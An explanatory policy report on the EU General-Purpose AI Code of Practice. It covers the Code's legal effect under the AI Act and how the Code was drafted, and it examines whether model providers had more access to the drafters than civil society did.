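# Public participation in the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice: shared rules and the scrutiny of individual models

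## What is the Code, and what does it ask providers to write about each model?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a set of voluntary commitments for companies that develop large AI models and offer them in the European Union. Following it is one way for them to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, which the Union adopted in June 2024. The European Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, and the Commission says more than 1,400 participants took part, from industry, academia, civil society, rightsholder groups and national governments. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that organised the drafting, now supervises the companies concerned.

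Outsiders could therefore comment on the rules, but when a company applies them to one of its models, it sends the documents it writes to the AI Office, not to the public.

### Which models the rules cover

A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and developers can build it into many different products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are familiar examples. Each can draft letters, write software and answer medical questions, and other firms use them in their own services. A model's provider is the company or body that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market.

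Providers of the most capable models have extra duties because those models carry what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to models at the frontier of capability. For example, a model might give competent help with cyberattacks to anyone who asks. Such risk is hard to measure, so the Act starts with a proxy, the amount of computation used in training. Article 51 of the amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would pass that mark in about twelve days.

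Passing the threshold only creates a presumption that a model carries systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model, exceptionally, carries no such risk. The Commission can reject the argument. It can also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must publish a list of the models that carry systemic risk, so outsiders can at least learn which models the extra duties apply to.

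### Articles 53, 55 and 56

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, inform the companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limits, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training content. Of these documents, only the training summary has to be public.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave); assess and mitigate the systemic risks; report serious incidents to the AI Office; and protect the model and its hardware against attackers. The document that serves as a single safety case for each model comes from the Code; Article 55 does not require one.

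Article 56 is the legal basis for the Code. The AI Office "may invite" all providers to help draw up codes of practice, and civil society, industry, academia and others "may support the process". The AI Office and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, must also "aim to ensure" that a code takes due account of the needs and interests of all interested parties, including affected persons. This weak wording permits wide participation without giving any group a right to it.

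### What the Code is worth in law

Signing the Code is voluntary. A signatory, meaning a provider that has signed the Code or one of its chapters, can withdraw its signature at any time, as the European Commission confirms in its guidance on signing. The Code's weight comes from an official finding of 1 August 2025, in which the Commission judged it adequate under Article 56. The AI Board, which according to Digital Policy Alert was to issue a separate assessment, reached the same view. According to MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, the Commission noted that the Code had no key performance indicators, accepted this because implementation was at an early stage, and encouraged participants to consider developing some. The finding covers the text of the Code, not whether signatories follow it.

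Because the Code is adequate, signatories may rely on it to demonstrate compliance with Articles 53 and 55. This does not give them a presumption of conformity, which the Act reserves for providers that comply with European harmonised standards, the technical standards that European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request. Commentators often overstate the Code's legal effect. MediaLaws, for example, calls it "legally-binding" and credits signatories with "a presumption of compliance with the AI Act".

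When a provider follows a harmonised standard, the regulator must presume that it conforms, as far as the standard covers the duty in question. A signatory of the Code gets no such presumption. It offers its adherence as evidence, which the Commission may still find insufficient. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* correctly states that adherence is not in itself conclusive evidence. Even this smaller benefit is temporary, since Articles 53 and 55 let providers rely on codes only until a harmonised standard is published.

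The European Union removed any remaining doubt about the legal effect of codes of practice when it amended the Act in July 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) states in recital 41 that codes of practice "have limited legal effect, and in particular do not grant a presumption of conformity". A recital explains a law but is not itself a rule. However, this one matches the operative wording of Articles 53 and 55.

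A second mistake is the claim in Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* that the Code "has general validity" through its endorsement. Until this summer, Article 56(6) allowed the Commission to give a code general validity within the Union, but only by an implementing act, a formal legal measure on which the member states vote in committee. Assessing a code as adequate was a separate step, in a different subparagraph.

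The Commission appears never to have approved the Code by implementing act. No such act has come to light, and the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code only as "an adequate voluntary tool". The Commission no longer has the power to approve it this way. The omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), removed that power from Article 56(6). The lawmakers' stated reason was that codes with so little legal effect do not strictly need such approval.

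The rewrite also changed who assesses whether a code is adequate. The AI Office and the AI Board used to do this together. Now the Commission does it, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board", so the Board, which represents the member states, only advises. Articles 53 and 55 still refer to an "approved" code, although the power to approve one no longer exists. Recital 41 addresses this by stating that providers should be able to rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. (The recital cites Article 54(2), which concerns authorised representatives; the drafters evidently meant Article 55(2).) The omnibus did not change the fallback in Article 56(9), which lets the Commission impose common rules by implementing act if the AI Office finds a code inadequate.

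### The chapters and who has signed

The Code has twelve commitments in three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters apply to all providers. The Transparency chapter comes with a standard form on which providers document each model. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) counts five measures in the Copyright chapter, including respecting rightsholders' reservations when collecting material from the web. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to the small number of providers whose models carry systemic risk, and most of what follows is about this chapter.

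In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, and Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha from Europe. Its April list had 28. The September list left out eight of these, none of them a major developer, and added one new signatory.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed the Safety and Security chapter alone. It therefore has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list, and neither is Meta, which announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued at the time that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act.

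The European Commission disagrees, saying that the Code "does not impose obligations" and only helps providers meet those they already have. The Commission has the stronger legal argument. Providers' duties do not come from the Code, because a company can refuse to sign it, as Meta did, or leave it later.

In practice, the Code also affects providers that do not sign it. They must report their own measures to the AI Office and explain how these satisfy the Act. The European Commission suggests that they do this with a gap analysis, which compares their measures with those in the Code. They may also face more requests for information and for access to their models so that the AI Office can evaluate them. People who commented on the drafts were therefore helping to shape a standard that can be applied to Meta, which rejected the Code, as well as to OpenAI, which signed it.

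In return, signatories mostly get predictability. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code. For the first year after the duties began on 2 August 2025, the AI Office also undertook to treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties with fines, although models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

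### Two documents, and two ways to look at them

A signatory of the Safety and Security chapter writes a Safety and Security Framework, which contains its general policy for managing systemic risk across its models. It also writes a Safety and Security Model Report (Model Report for short), in which it gives the AI Office its risk assessment, its safeguards and its reasons for considering one particular model fit for release under that policy. A company with several such models would ordinarily have one Safety and Security Framework and a Model Report for each model.

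The Code leaves providers a good deal of room in writing their risk frameworks. According to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the final version has less detail than earlier drafts on what a framework should contain and puts more weight on general principles. The firm's lawyers suspected that the Commission was hoping for a consensus to emerge from the market. Because general principles settle fewer cases in advance, two companies could both follow the Code and still differ over how much testing is enough or how much risk is too much. An outsider would have to read what each had written to find out.

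"Public oversight" can mean two different activities. In framework-level participation, the public gives input on rules that apply to every model, before anyone assesses a particular model under them. Commenting on a draft of the Code is an obvious example. ("Framework" here means the shared set of rules, not a company's Safety and Security Framework.) In model-level scrutiny, someone outside the provider examines the evidence and reasoning offered for one particular model. The AI Office can do this, and in principle so could an independent laboratory, a university group or a journalist if they had the documents.

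Every provider must set limits on the systemic risk it will accept. During the drafting, a civil society group could make a good case that these limits should be measurable, or that providers should fix them before testing begins, without knowing anything about future models. A provider might then adopt the limit that its models must not enable an untrained person to disable a power grid, and report two years later that a new model stays within it. To check that claim, someone would have to find out which tests the provider ran, how hard the testers tried to get dangerous help out of the model, whether the tested version had the same safeguards as the version on sale, and whether the results support the decision to release the model.

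## How was the Code drafted, and who took part?

On 30 July 2024, two days before the AI Act entered into force, the AI Office opened a public consultation on what the Code should contain and a call for applications to join the Plenary, the body that would discuss each draft until the Code was finished. Any interested person or organisation could respond to the consultation, but it took place only once, before there was any text. Plenary members could attend meetings and comment in writing on every draft, so the rules for joining the Plenary mattered much more.

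### Who could join the Plenary

The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest to Participate in the Drawing-up* (2024) gave applicants 26 days in the middle of summer, until 25 August, to apply. Model providers had to show that they operated in the Union or had taken genuine steps towards doing so, such as designating a legal representative there. Industry associations and companies that build products on other firms' models had to meet a similar test and also show a legitimate interest in the Code.

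Civil society and rightsholder groups had to meet stricter criteria. They had to already have a presence in the Union, have a legitimate interest, and show that they represented the people the Code would affect. The AI Office encouraged organisations that represented only themselves, including single rightsholders, to work through a representative body.

Academics and independent experts did not need a presence in Europe, but they had to prove expertise in at least one of the Code's topics. They took part as individuals, not on behalf of their universities. An American professor could therefore join based on her publications, while an American advocacy group without a European office could join only if the AI Office accepted it as an organisation with relevant expertise.

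Every organisation also had to be on the Transparency Register, the EU's public database of bodies that try to influence its laws and policies. Small groups new to EU policy had to register first, within the same 26 days, while companies that already lobbied in Brussels had nothing new to do. The AI Office did not pay participants.

### What the consultation collected

The consultation stayed open until 18 September. The questionnaire's main headings were rules for all general-purpose models, rules for models with systemic risk, and the later review of the Code, according to a copy that COMMUNIA (2024), an association that campaigns for the public domain, published with its answers. Respondents could limit their answers to the parts they knew about, and could attach one document.

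The AI Office received 427 submissions. According to CEPIC (2024), a trade association for picture agencies, 32% came from industry, 25% from rightsholders, 16% from civil society and 13% from academia. The breakdown does not assign the remaining 14%. Most of the companies cannot have been developers of large models, because there are few such developers. At least half of all respondents were start-ups or organisations with fewer than 49 employees.

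The closed questions produced broad agreement. About 90% of respondents supported data governance as a way of reducing risk, and as many supported designing models to be reliable, fair and secure. These answers could help the drafters choose headings, but hardly anyone opposes data governance in the abstract, so the answers gave little guidance on how demanding the rules under each heading should be.

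### The working groups and their Chairs

The AI Office divided the Plenary into four working groups, and participants could join as many as they liked. It recruited the drafters through the same call, from academics and independent experts who volunteered. On 30 September 2024, it presented five chairs and eight vice-chairs (together, the Chairs). IEU Monitoring (2024), a news site on EU policy, republished their names and biographies.

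| Group | Subject | Chairs and vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transparency and copyright, including documentation for the AI Office and for companies that build on a model | Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert (co-chairs), Rishi Bommasani, Céline Castets-Renard |
| 2 | Identification and assessment of systemic risk, including model evaluations and adversarial testing | Matthias Samwald (chair), Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
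| 3 | Technical measures against systemic risk, including cybersecurity | Yoshua Bengio (chair), Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| 4 | Providers' internal risk management and governance, including the reporting of serious incidents | Marietje Schaake (chair), Markus Anderljung, Anka Reuel |

Nine of the thirteen Chairs worked in Groups 2, 3 and 4, which covered what became the Safety and Security chapter, a set of rules for a handful of companies. The AI Office itself drafted a related document, the template for the public summary of training content, and asked the Plenary for comments on it separately.

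The selection criteria were expertise, the ability to run a process of this size, and independence, with attention to gender and geographic balance. Independence meant having no financial or other interest that could affect a Chair's impartiality. Candidates had to declare their interests, but the AI Office said only that it "might" publish the declarations of those it appointed. Past employment in the industry evidently did not disqualify candidates, since Zacherl had worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, before helping to build the technical team of the UK AI Safety Institute. Rajkumar had co-founded that institute as an adviser to the British government. Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, shared the 2018 Turing Award. Peukert is a professor of copyright law, and Schaake sat in the European Parliament for ten years.

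The Chairs wrote every draft. The AI Office described their main task as synthesising submissions, and wanted a final Code that would reflect those submissions "as far as possible" while implementing the Act convincingly. This left the Chairs a great deal of discretion. If a company wanted a measure deleted and a charity wanted it strengthened, the Chairs could not satisfy both and had to choose. The AI Office asked participants to look for common ground and spoke of consensus, but it gave them no vote on the text.

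The AI Office did more than the Commission's term "facilitator" suggests. It chose the Chairs, ran the meetings and could hire contractors to consolidate the comments. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the Chairs also list legal advice from the AI Office among the features of the process. The Chairs were therefore independent of the companies but worked with legal advice from the office that was to assess, together with the AI Board, whether the Code was adequate. This does not show that officials dictated any wording.

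### Three drafts in four months

Nearly 1,000 people attended the first Plenary, held online on 30 September 2024. According to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the meeting was open only to eligible applicants who had signed up by the August deadline. At the meeting, the AI Office presented the first results of the consultation.

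The Chairs had about six weeks to write the first draft. They drew on the consultation and on a workshop with model providers on 23 October, the first of several that other participants could not attend. When the Commission published the draft on 14 November, the Chairs described it as "light in detail". They explained in the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that they had not had time for detailed proposals, and included open questions to show where they most wanted advice.

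Each of the three drafts then went through a similar round of meetings and written comments.

| Draft | Published | Written comments due | Days allowed | Survey responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 November 2024 | 28 November, noon | 14 | 354 |
| Second | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 27 | 336 |
| Third | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 19 | No separate total |

In the week after the first draft came out, one working group met on each of four days, and on the fifth the Chairs reported back to the whole Plenary. The meetings were open to hundreds of people, too many for everyone to speak. *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), the European Office of Cyprus' copy of the Commission's announcement, states that the AI Office would invite "a balanced set of stakeholders" to speak from among those who had expressed an interest, but it does not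 define "balanced". Everyone else could ask the Chairs questions and answer the Chairs' questions in interactive polls.

Written comments were the only channel in which every participant could address the whole text at length. ACT | The App Association, a trade group for app developers, commented on the first draft by completing a survey form, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Respondents gave each measure one of four ratings, from "removed in its entirety" to "close to where it needs to be". They could then explain the rating, suggest improvements and propose a performance indicator, in boxes of up to 2,000 characters each. ACT wanted ready-made templates for the documents that providers must keep, and it proposed the share of pre-filled fields in a template as an indicator.

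The format limited how much of an organisation's thinking could reach the Chairs. Each organisation could send only one response, in which a contact person had to combine the views of all its representatives. Respondents could upload a supporting document, but the AI Office warned them to repeat its content in the text boxes if they wanted the Chairs to engage with it. A group with a long legal analysis therefore had to split it up to fit the form. The AI Office treated the responses as confidential, so the public can read only those that their senders chose to publish, as ACT did.

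The Chairs produced the second draft three weeks after comments on the first had closed. To read all 354 responses in that time, they would have had to get through about 17 a day, including weekends, in addition to writing the draft. They attributed the draft's gaps to the short interval and warned that some passages might be unchanged only because they had "not addressed" them yet. In the same weeks, they presented their work to the AI Board and to members of the European Parliament.

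Participants had 27 days to respond to the second draft, nearly twice as long as for the first, though the period included Christmas and New Year. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), the working groups were to meet between 13 and 17 January, with separate sessions for transparency and copyright, but written comments were due on 15 January. The sessions on governance and copyright came after that date, so participants could not hear the Chairs explain those parts before submitting written comments. The original call had described a more sensible arrangement, in which participants could comment at a meeting "or within two weeks in writing".

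The third draft was due in the week of 17 February but came out on 11 March. The Chairs published it with a summary and an interactive website to make the long text easier to follow. This time the working groups met in the week of 17 March, and the summary Plenary was set for 28 March, two days before comments closed, so participants could discuss the draft before submitting written comments. The European Commission also announced in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) that the Chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and for companies that build on others' models.

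### From the missed deadline to publication

The Act required a finished Code by 2 May 2025. No Code was ready by then, and the AI Office promised publication "by August", according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act deadline missed as EU GPAI Code delayed until August* (2025). On 12 May Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, said that providers would see the final text in July. Newman (2025), in *AI model providers to see EU code of practice in July*, attributed the delay to efforts to align the Code with the Commission's separate guidelines on the same rules and to win the support of the major AI companies while the US government was applying pressure. If Newman is right, the Commission was weighing the companies' willingness to sign after the Plenary's deadline for written comments had passed.

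A week before publication, PYMNTS's *European Commission Delays Release of AI Act’s Code of Practice* (2025), relaying a Reuters report of 3 July, raised a further concern that the release might slip to the end of the year. But the Commission spokesperson whom Reuters quoted had spoken of the timing "to implement" the Code, not to release it.

The Commission published the Code on 10 July, 69 days late and 23 days before providers' duties began. In its announcement, which appears in the European Office of Cyprus' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the Commission said it had "received" the final version from the thirteen experts. The Chairs were therefore still the named authors at the last step, and the Commission describes the three chapters as separately authored.

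The final stage of drafting was also the least open. The Chairs presented the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) as the basis for the last drafting round, and the published timetable included no later draft for the Plenary to comment on. The Code was published 102 days after written comments closed on 30 March, a longer period than the 60 days the Plenary had in total for written comments on all three drafts. Participants could influence the Chairs' work in those months through the comments they had already sent, but they had no scheduled chance to respond in writing to new wording.

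### What the participation figures count

The Commission and the AI Office have given several figures for participation, which count different things. The consultation received 427 submissions, which people could send without joining the Plenary. A separate call for participants attracted almost 1,000 organisations and individuals, according to the European Commission's *Industry, academia and civil society contribute to the work* (2024). CEPIC seems to have confused the two in an article that reports more than 1,000 written submissions but also gives the number of respondents as 427.

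The Commission counted nearly 1,000 attendees at the kick-off. It usually described the Plenary after that as having around 1,000 stakeholders, including representatives of the member states and international observers. Neither figure is a count of organisations, since one organisation could send different people to different working groups.

On the day of the Code's publication, the AI Office thanked participants in a message reproduced in CEPIC's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). It reported more than 1,400 stakeholders, 18 working group meetings and Plenaries, and more than 1,600 feedback responses across three drafting rounds. The Commission's announcement the same day gave a figure of over 1,000 stakeholders. The two figures are compatible, but the AI Office did not explain where the additional 400 came from. It may have added the 427 consultation submissions to the nearly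 1,000 members of the Plenary, which gives about 1,400. If so, it counted organisations such as CEPIC twice, because they made submissions and also joined the Plenary.

The 18 meetings are easier to reconstruct. There was a kick-off meeting, then four working group meetings and a Plenary in the November round, and five working group meetings and a Plenary in the January round. If the March round followed the January pattern, the total is 1 + 5 + 6 + 6 = 18. The message refers to meetings "with all stakeholder categories", so the 18 do not include the provider workshops.

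The figure of 1,600 responses gives a rough idea of how many participants were active. Spread evenly over three rounds, it comes to about 530 a round. Divided by 1,400 stakeholders, that is 38 responses for every 100 of them:

1,600 ÷ 3 ≈ 533, and 533 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 0.38.

The calculation assumes that both rounded totals are exact, that all 1,400 stakeholders could respond in every round, and that nobody responded twice in the same round. On those assumptions, at least 62% of stakeholders sent nothing in an average round. Some of them may still have had their views included, because an organisation's single response could represent several people whom the AI Office may have counted separately.

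Even 38 responses per 100 stakeholders is probably too high. The Chairs reported 354 responses on the first draft and 336 on the second, or about 25 and 24 per 100 stakeholders. For the three surveys to total 1,600, the third would have needed 910 responses, more than the first two combined. That is possible, since it was the last chance to comment, but a simpler explanation is that the AI Office included the consultation's 427 submissions in the total. That would leave about 480 responses for the third draft.

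The 1,600 responses may have come from fewer than 1,600 respondents, because the same participant could have answered every survey. For example, the 690 responses to the first two drafts could have come from as few as 354 participants, if everyone who commented on the second draft had also commented on the first.

The totals also don't show which groups these people belonged to. The survey on the first draft asked respondents to identify with one of eleven categories, including model providers, civil society organisations and rightsholder organisations, so the AI Office could have broken the responses down by group. The Chairs gave only totals in their opening statements to the later drafts. CEPIC reported two industry submissions for each one from civil society, but that ratio is for the consultation, which closed eight weeks before the first draft was available for comment.

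## Did civil society and industry have equal access?

A breakdown of the survey responses by group would not show how much weight each group had, because model providers could also talk to the Chairs in their own workshops. Civil society got one such workshop, after the third draft. Providers could also refuse to sign the finished Code, and the Commission badly wanted them to sign.

Google nevertheless complained that the other participants outweighed developers. They did outnumber developers, but influence also depended on how directly a group could speak to the Chairs and what it could threaten to do if it disliked the result, and providers had the advantage in both.

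| Channel | Model providers | Civil society |
|---|---|---|
| Written survey on each draft | Yes, with the same form and deadline | Yes, with the same form and deadline |
| Working groups and Plenaries | Yes | Yes |
| Separate workshops with the Chairs | From October 2024, planned for all four drafting rounds | One, after the third draft |
| Events on the final text before publication | A workshop in the week of 30 June 2025, and the closing Plenary | The closing Plenary on 3 July 2025 |

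### Where the evidence comes from

Most of the public evidence on access comes from *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation that Corporate Europe Observatory published with the German organisation LobbyControl on 30 April 2025. Both groups campaign against corporate influence on politics. They interviewed insiders and analysed lobby papers, some confidential, from Google, Microsoft and Meta.

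The investigators were arguing for a position, and several of their sources are anonymous. They published ten weeks before the Code came out, too early to cover the end of the drafting. When they published, the Commission and the AI Office had not answered their questions.

Some of the findings are better supported than others. The Commission itself announced the provider workshops. Named participants described the meeting rules, the missing participant list and the single workshop for civil society. One of their organisations, the European Writers' Council, confirmed its part in the investigation and repeated its criticism in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025). But the claim that the AI Office never circulated the minutes of the provider workshops rests on unnamed sources.

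### Written comments and Plenary meetings

The written surveys were the most equal channel. Google and a charity with two employees had the same text boxes and the same 14 days to comment on the first draft.

According to Corporate Europe Observatory, civil society organisations often relied on one or two people to follow the whole process. A source at a non-profit claimed that the big technology firms have more policy staff than all civil society organisations combined. The investigation gives no headcount to support this, but a much smaller gap would still matter, because one person had two weeks to read the draft, consult colleagues and write the response, while a large company could give each chapter to a different lawyer.

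The AI Office tightly controlled who could speak at the meetings. Participants submitted questions in advance through Slido, an online polling tool, and voted for the ones they wanted the Chairs to answer. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular, although sources told the investigators that it sometimes sidestepped controversial ones. Participants could not unmute themselves, and there was no chat. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a fundamental rights organisation, said they could only react to speakers with emojis. Anyone who wanted to speak had to apply for a slot, and the deadline could fall before the AI Office had shared the document under discussion.

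Some of these restrictions are unavoidable in an online meeting with hundreds of people, and they applied to providers too, but they disadvantaged civil society more. A provider whose question missed the top ten could ask it again at the next provider workshop, while a charity had no other meeting with the Chairs for most of the process.

Participants also had trouble finding one another. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, asked for a full list of individual participants and did not get one. She wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked people up afterwards to find possible allies. Building a coalition this way is difficult with two weeks to comment, especially for groups that do not already know each other from Brussels.

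The AI Office could have published a list of participants, as the European Commission did for the next code under the AI Act, on marking and labelling AI-generated content. The Commission put that list online with the minutes of the first working group meetings.

### The contractors who handled the comments

The AI Office hired three contractors to support the drafting: the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera, and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's sources, the contractors handled communications, prepared meetings by collecting questions, and reviewed or summarised written comments. The Chairs may have relied heavily on such summaries because they had so little time between the first two drafts.

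All three contractors had ties to companies that the Code would cover. In 2023, Wavestone announced that Microsoft had chosen it to help French companies adopt Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Wavestone received a Microsoft partner award at the end of 2024, when it was already working for the AI Office. Intellera had belonged to Accenture since April 2024, and Accenture describes itself as a key partner of companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. CEPS's corporate members, which pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year, included Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business.

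It is less clear whether these ties broke any rule. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa, told the investigators that the Commission has wide discretion in hiring consultants and that ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. He still thought the arrangement might be problematic "from a political, democratic or representative point of view". He considered it important to know whether the contractors had declared their ties and whether the Commission had checked them. Wavestone would not say what it had done for the AI Office, and the other two did not respond. The investigation gives no example of a contractor slanting a summary.

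The two campaign groups complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), they filed the complaint on 4 June 2025 and said the Commission had not answered their follow-up questions. The journalist Cynthia Kroet reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the groups argued the Commission should have rejected consultancies with a commercial stake in the rules, because its tender barred contractors with conflicting interests that might harm their performance.

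The complaint had a precedent in a 2020 case, in which the Ombudsman warned against awarding policy contracts to firms with an interest in the market concerned. This was probably the BlackRock case. According to Keating's *EU watchdog slams Commission for appointing BlackRock as ESG finance advisor*, the Ombudsman found that the Commission had not adequately considered conflicts of interest when it hired the investment company to study banking rules.

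No decision on the 2025 complaint appears to have been published. A 2026 Brussels Times article, *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*, listed three ongoing inquiries into AI in the EU administration, none about the contractors.

Two of those inquiries are easy to confuse with the contractors' case. One, on AI standards, follows a separate complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The other examines possible gaps between the AI Act and the Code, and matches a complaint from a member of the European Parliament described in the Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. The public record contains no ruling on whether the contractors had a conflict of interest.

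### The provider workshops

The AI Office announced the first provider workshop on 11 October 2024, twelve days before it took place. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) explains that providers are the Code's main addressees under Article 56 and "thus" had the opportunity to discuss its content in workshops as well as in the working groups. The Chairs would lead the discussion and ask questions based, for instance, on providers' consultation responses.

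Article 56 partly supports this reasoning, since it lets the AI Office invite providers to take part and states only that others "may support the process". But it does not mention separate meetings.

Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a European think tank, told the campaigners that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise because the AI Office included civil society, which the Act did not require, and gave providers direct access. Farrell is right about the Act, but it did not require closed workshops for providers either. The AI Office chose how much access each group had, so it can reasonably be asked to defend the difference.

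A better defence is that providers had information the Chairs needed. A Chair drafting a rule on model testing has to find out whether a company could run the tests in the weeks before a release, and much of the relevant experience is unpublished. Engineers may also speak more freely in private. The workshops were held under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

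That argument works well for the Safety and Security chapter but much less well for copyright, which was also on the agenda of the first workshop. Writers and publishers know at least as much as AI companies about how authors license their work and reserve their rights, but they had no comparable series of meetings with the Chairs.

Corporate Europe Observatory counted fifteen US companies on a reported list of invitees, "nearly half of the total", which suggests the list had just over 30 names. The US companies included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. The European invitees included Mistral AI from France and Silo AI from Finland. The list does not show who attended.

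Neither the Commission nor the campaigners appear to have published the number of workshops. Under the October announcement, providers were to have direct discussions with the Chairs "during the four drafting rounds", which implies at least four workshops. Providers also had a head start, because their first workshop took place three weeks before the first draft, and the working groups began discussing the text only after the draft was out. Other participants had by then answered the consultation and attended the kick-off Plenary, but neither allowed the back-and-forth with the Chairs that the workshop was meant to provide.

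Civil society organisations had long asked for a workshop of their own. They got one only after the third draft, when, van der Geest says, they heard that "there would only be minor changes possible". The timing made the meeting much less useful. In October, the Chairs could still have reorganised a chapter in response to a good argument, but by the spring they were protecting compromises they had reached with other participants over three drafts.

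#### The missing minutes

The October announcement included a safeguard: the AI Office would draw up "high-level meeting minutes" of the workshop and make them available to all Plenary participants. On a later page about the Code, the European Commission again stated that the AI Office was ensuring transparency about these discussions. According to the campaigners' sources, participants never received the minutes. The AI Office may well have written and filed them, but there is no sign that it published them during the drafting.

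Without minutes, nobody outside the room could challenge what the companies said. Suppose a provider told the Chairs that a proposed safety test would delay every release by six months. An academic who had run a similar test in two weeks would have had good reason to object, but would not have known about the claim. Even a summary without names would have helped, and the Chatham House Rule would have allowed it.

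Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told Kroet, in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels". This appears to conflict with the Commission's own announcement, which offered providers workshops "in addition to" the meetings for everyone. Regnier may have meant only the surveys and the Plenary, for which his description is largely accurate.

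Outside observers disagreed about the process as a whole. Chatham House's comment *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) calls the process "transparent, inclusive", but also records complaints that the speed of the drafting and the technical knowledge it required kept people out. It recommends a public report on the lessons of the process, including which meetings should be open and which closed.

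### Were developers "heavily outweighed"?

Google complained to the Commission in a private meeting in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Corporate Europe Observatory says only a superficial reading could support this claim.

The complaint has more merit than that. The campaigners put the number of other participating organisations at 350, so the just over 30 invited providers would be about one in twelve of the total. A group that small could not have voted its questions into the Slido top ten against determined opposition. The Chairs also had to read many more comments from people who would never have to follow the Code than from companies that would. A developer could reasonably worry that a measure would look popular because hundreds of participants who would not have to carry it out liked it.

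But numbers mattered less than Google implied, because the AI Office gave participants no vote on the text. Trade associations and companies that build on general-purpose models also took part in the Plenary, and on some questions their interests were close to those of the developers. Developers could also explain their practical objections to popular measures to the Chairs at workshops, where no civil society group was present to reply.

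### The power to refuse to sign

The Code was voluntary, and the Commission would have been embarrassed if the leading developers had ignored it. A civil society representative told the campaigners that without the companies' signatures the Code would be "a joke". The representative expected the drafters to refuse some of what the companies wanted but give them "enough to get them to sign".

In early 2025, Meta's chief lobbyist said that the company would not sign the Code without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, treat Meta's February statement as an outright refusal, made months before the text was final. Paul Nemitz is a former Commission director, and Amin Oueslati works for The Future Society, an AI governance organisation. They argue that some people in the EU had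 made the signatures of large technology companies "the currency of the Code's success", which let those companies weaken the text by threatening not to sign.

The Commission's conduct before publication fits this account. On 27 June 2025, Kroet (2025) reported on a document describing a workshop the following week, where the AI Office would discuss the final Code and the "benefits of signing" it. When the Code came out, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, called it "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs" and invited all providers to sign, according to the AI Data & Analytics Network. Meta, Google and OpenAI were still undecided a day later, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*.

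The threat not to sign had limits, though, because the AI Act binds providers either way. Nemitz and Oueslati point out that the Commission could have adopted the Code without the companies' signatures, and even made it stricter.

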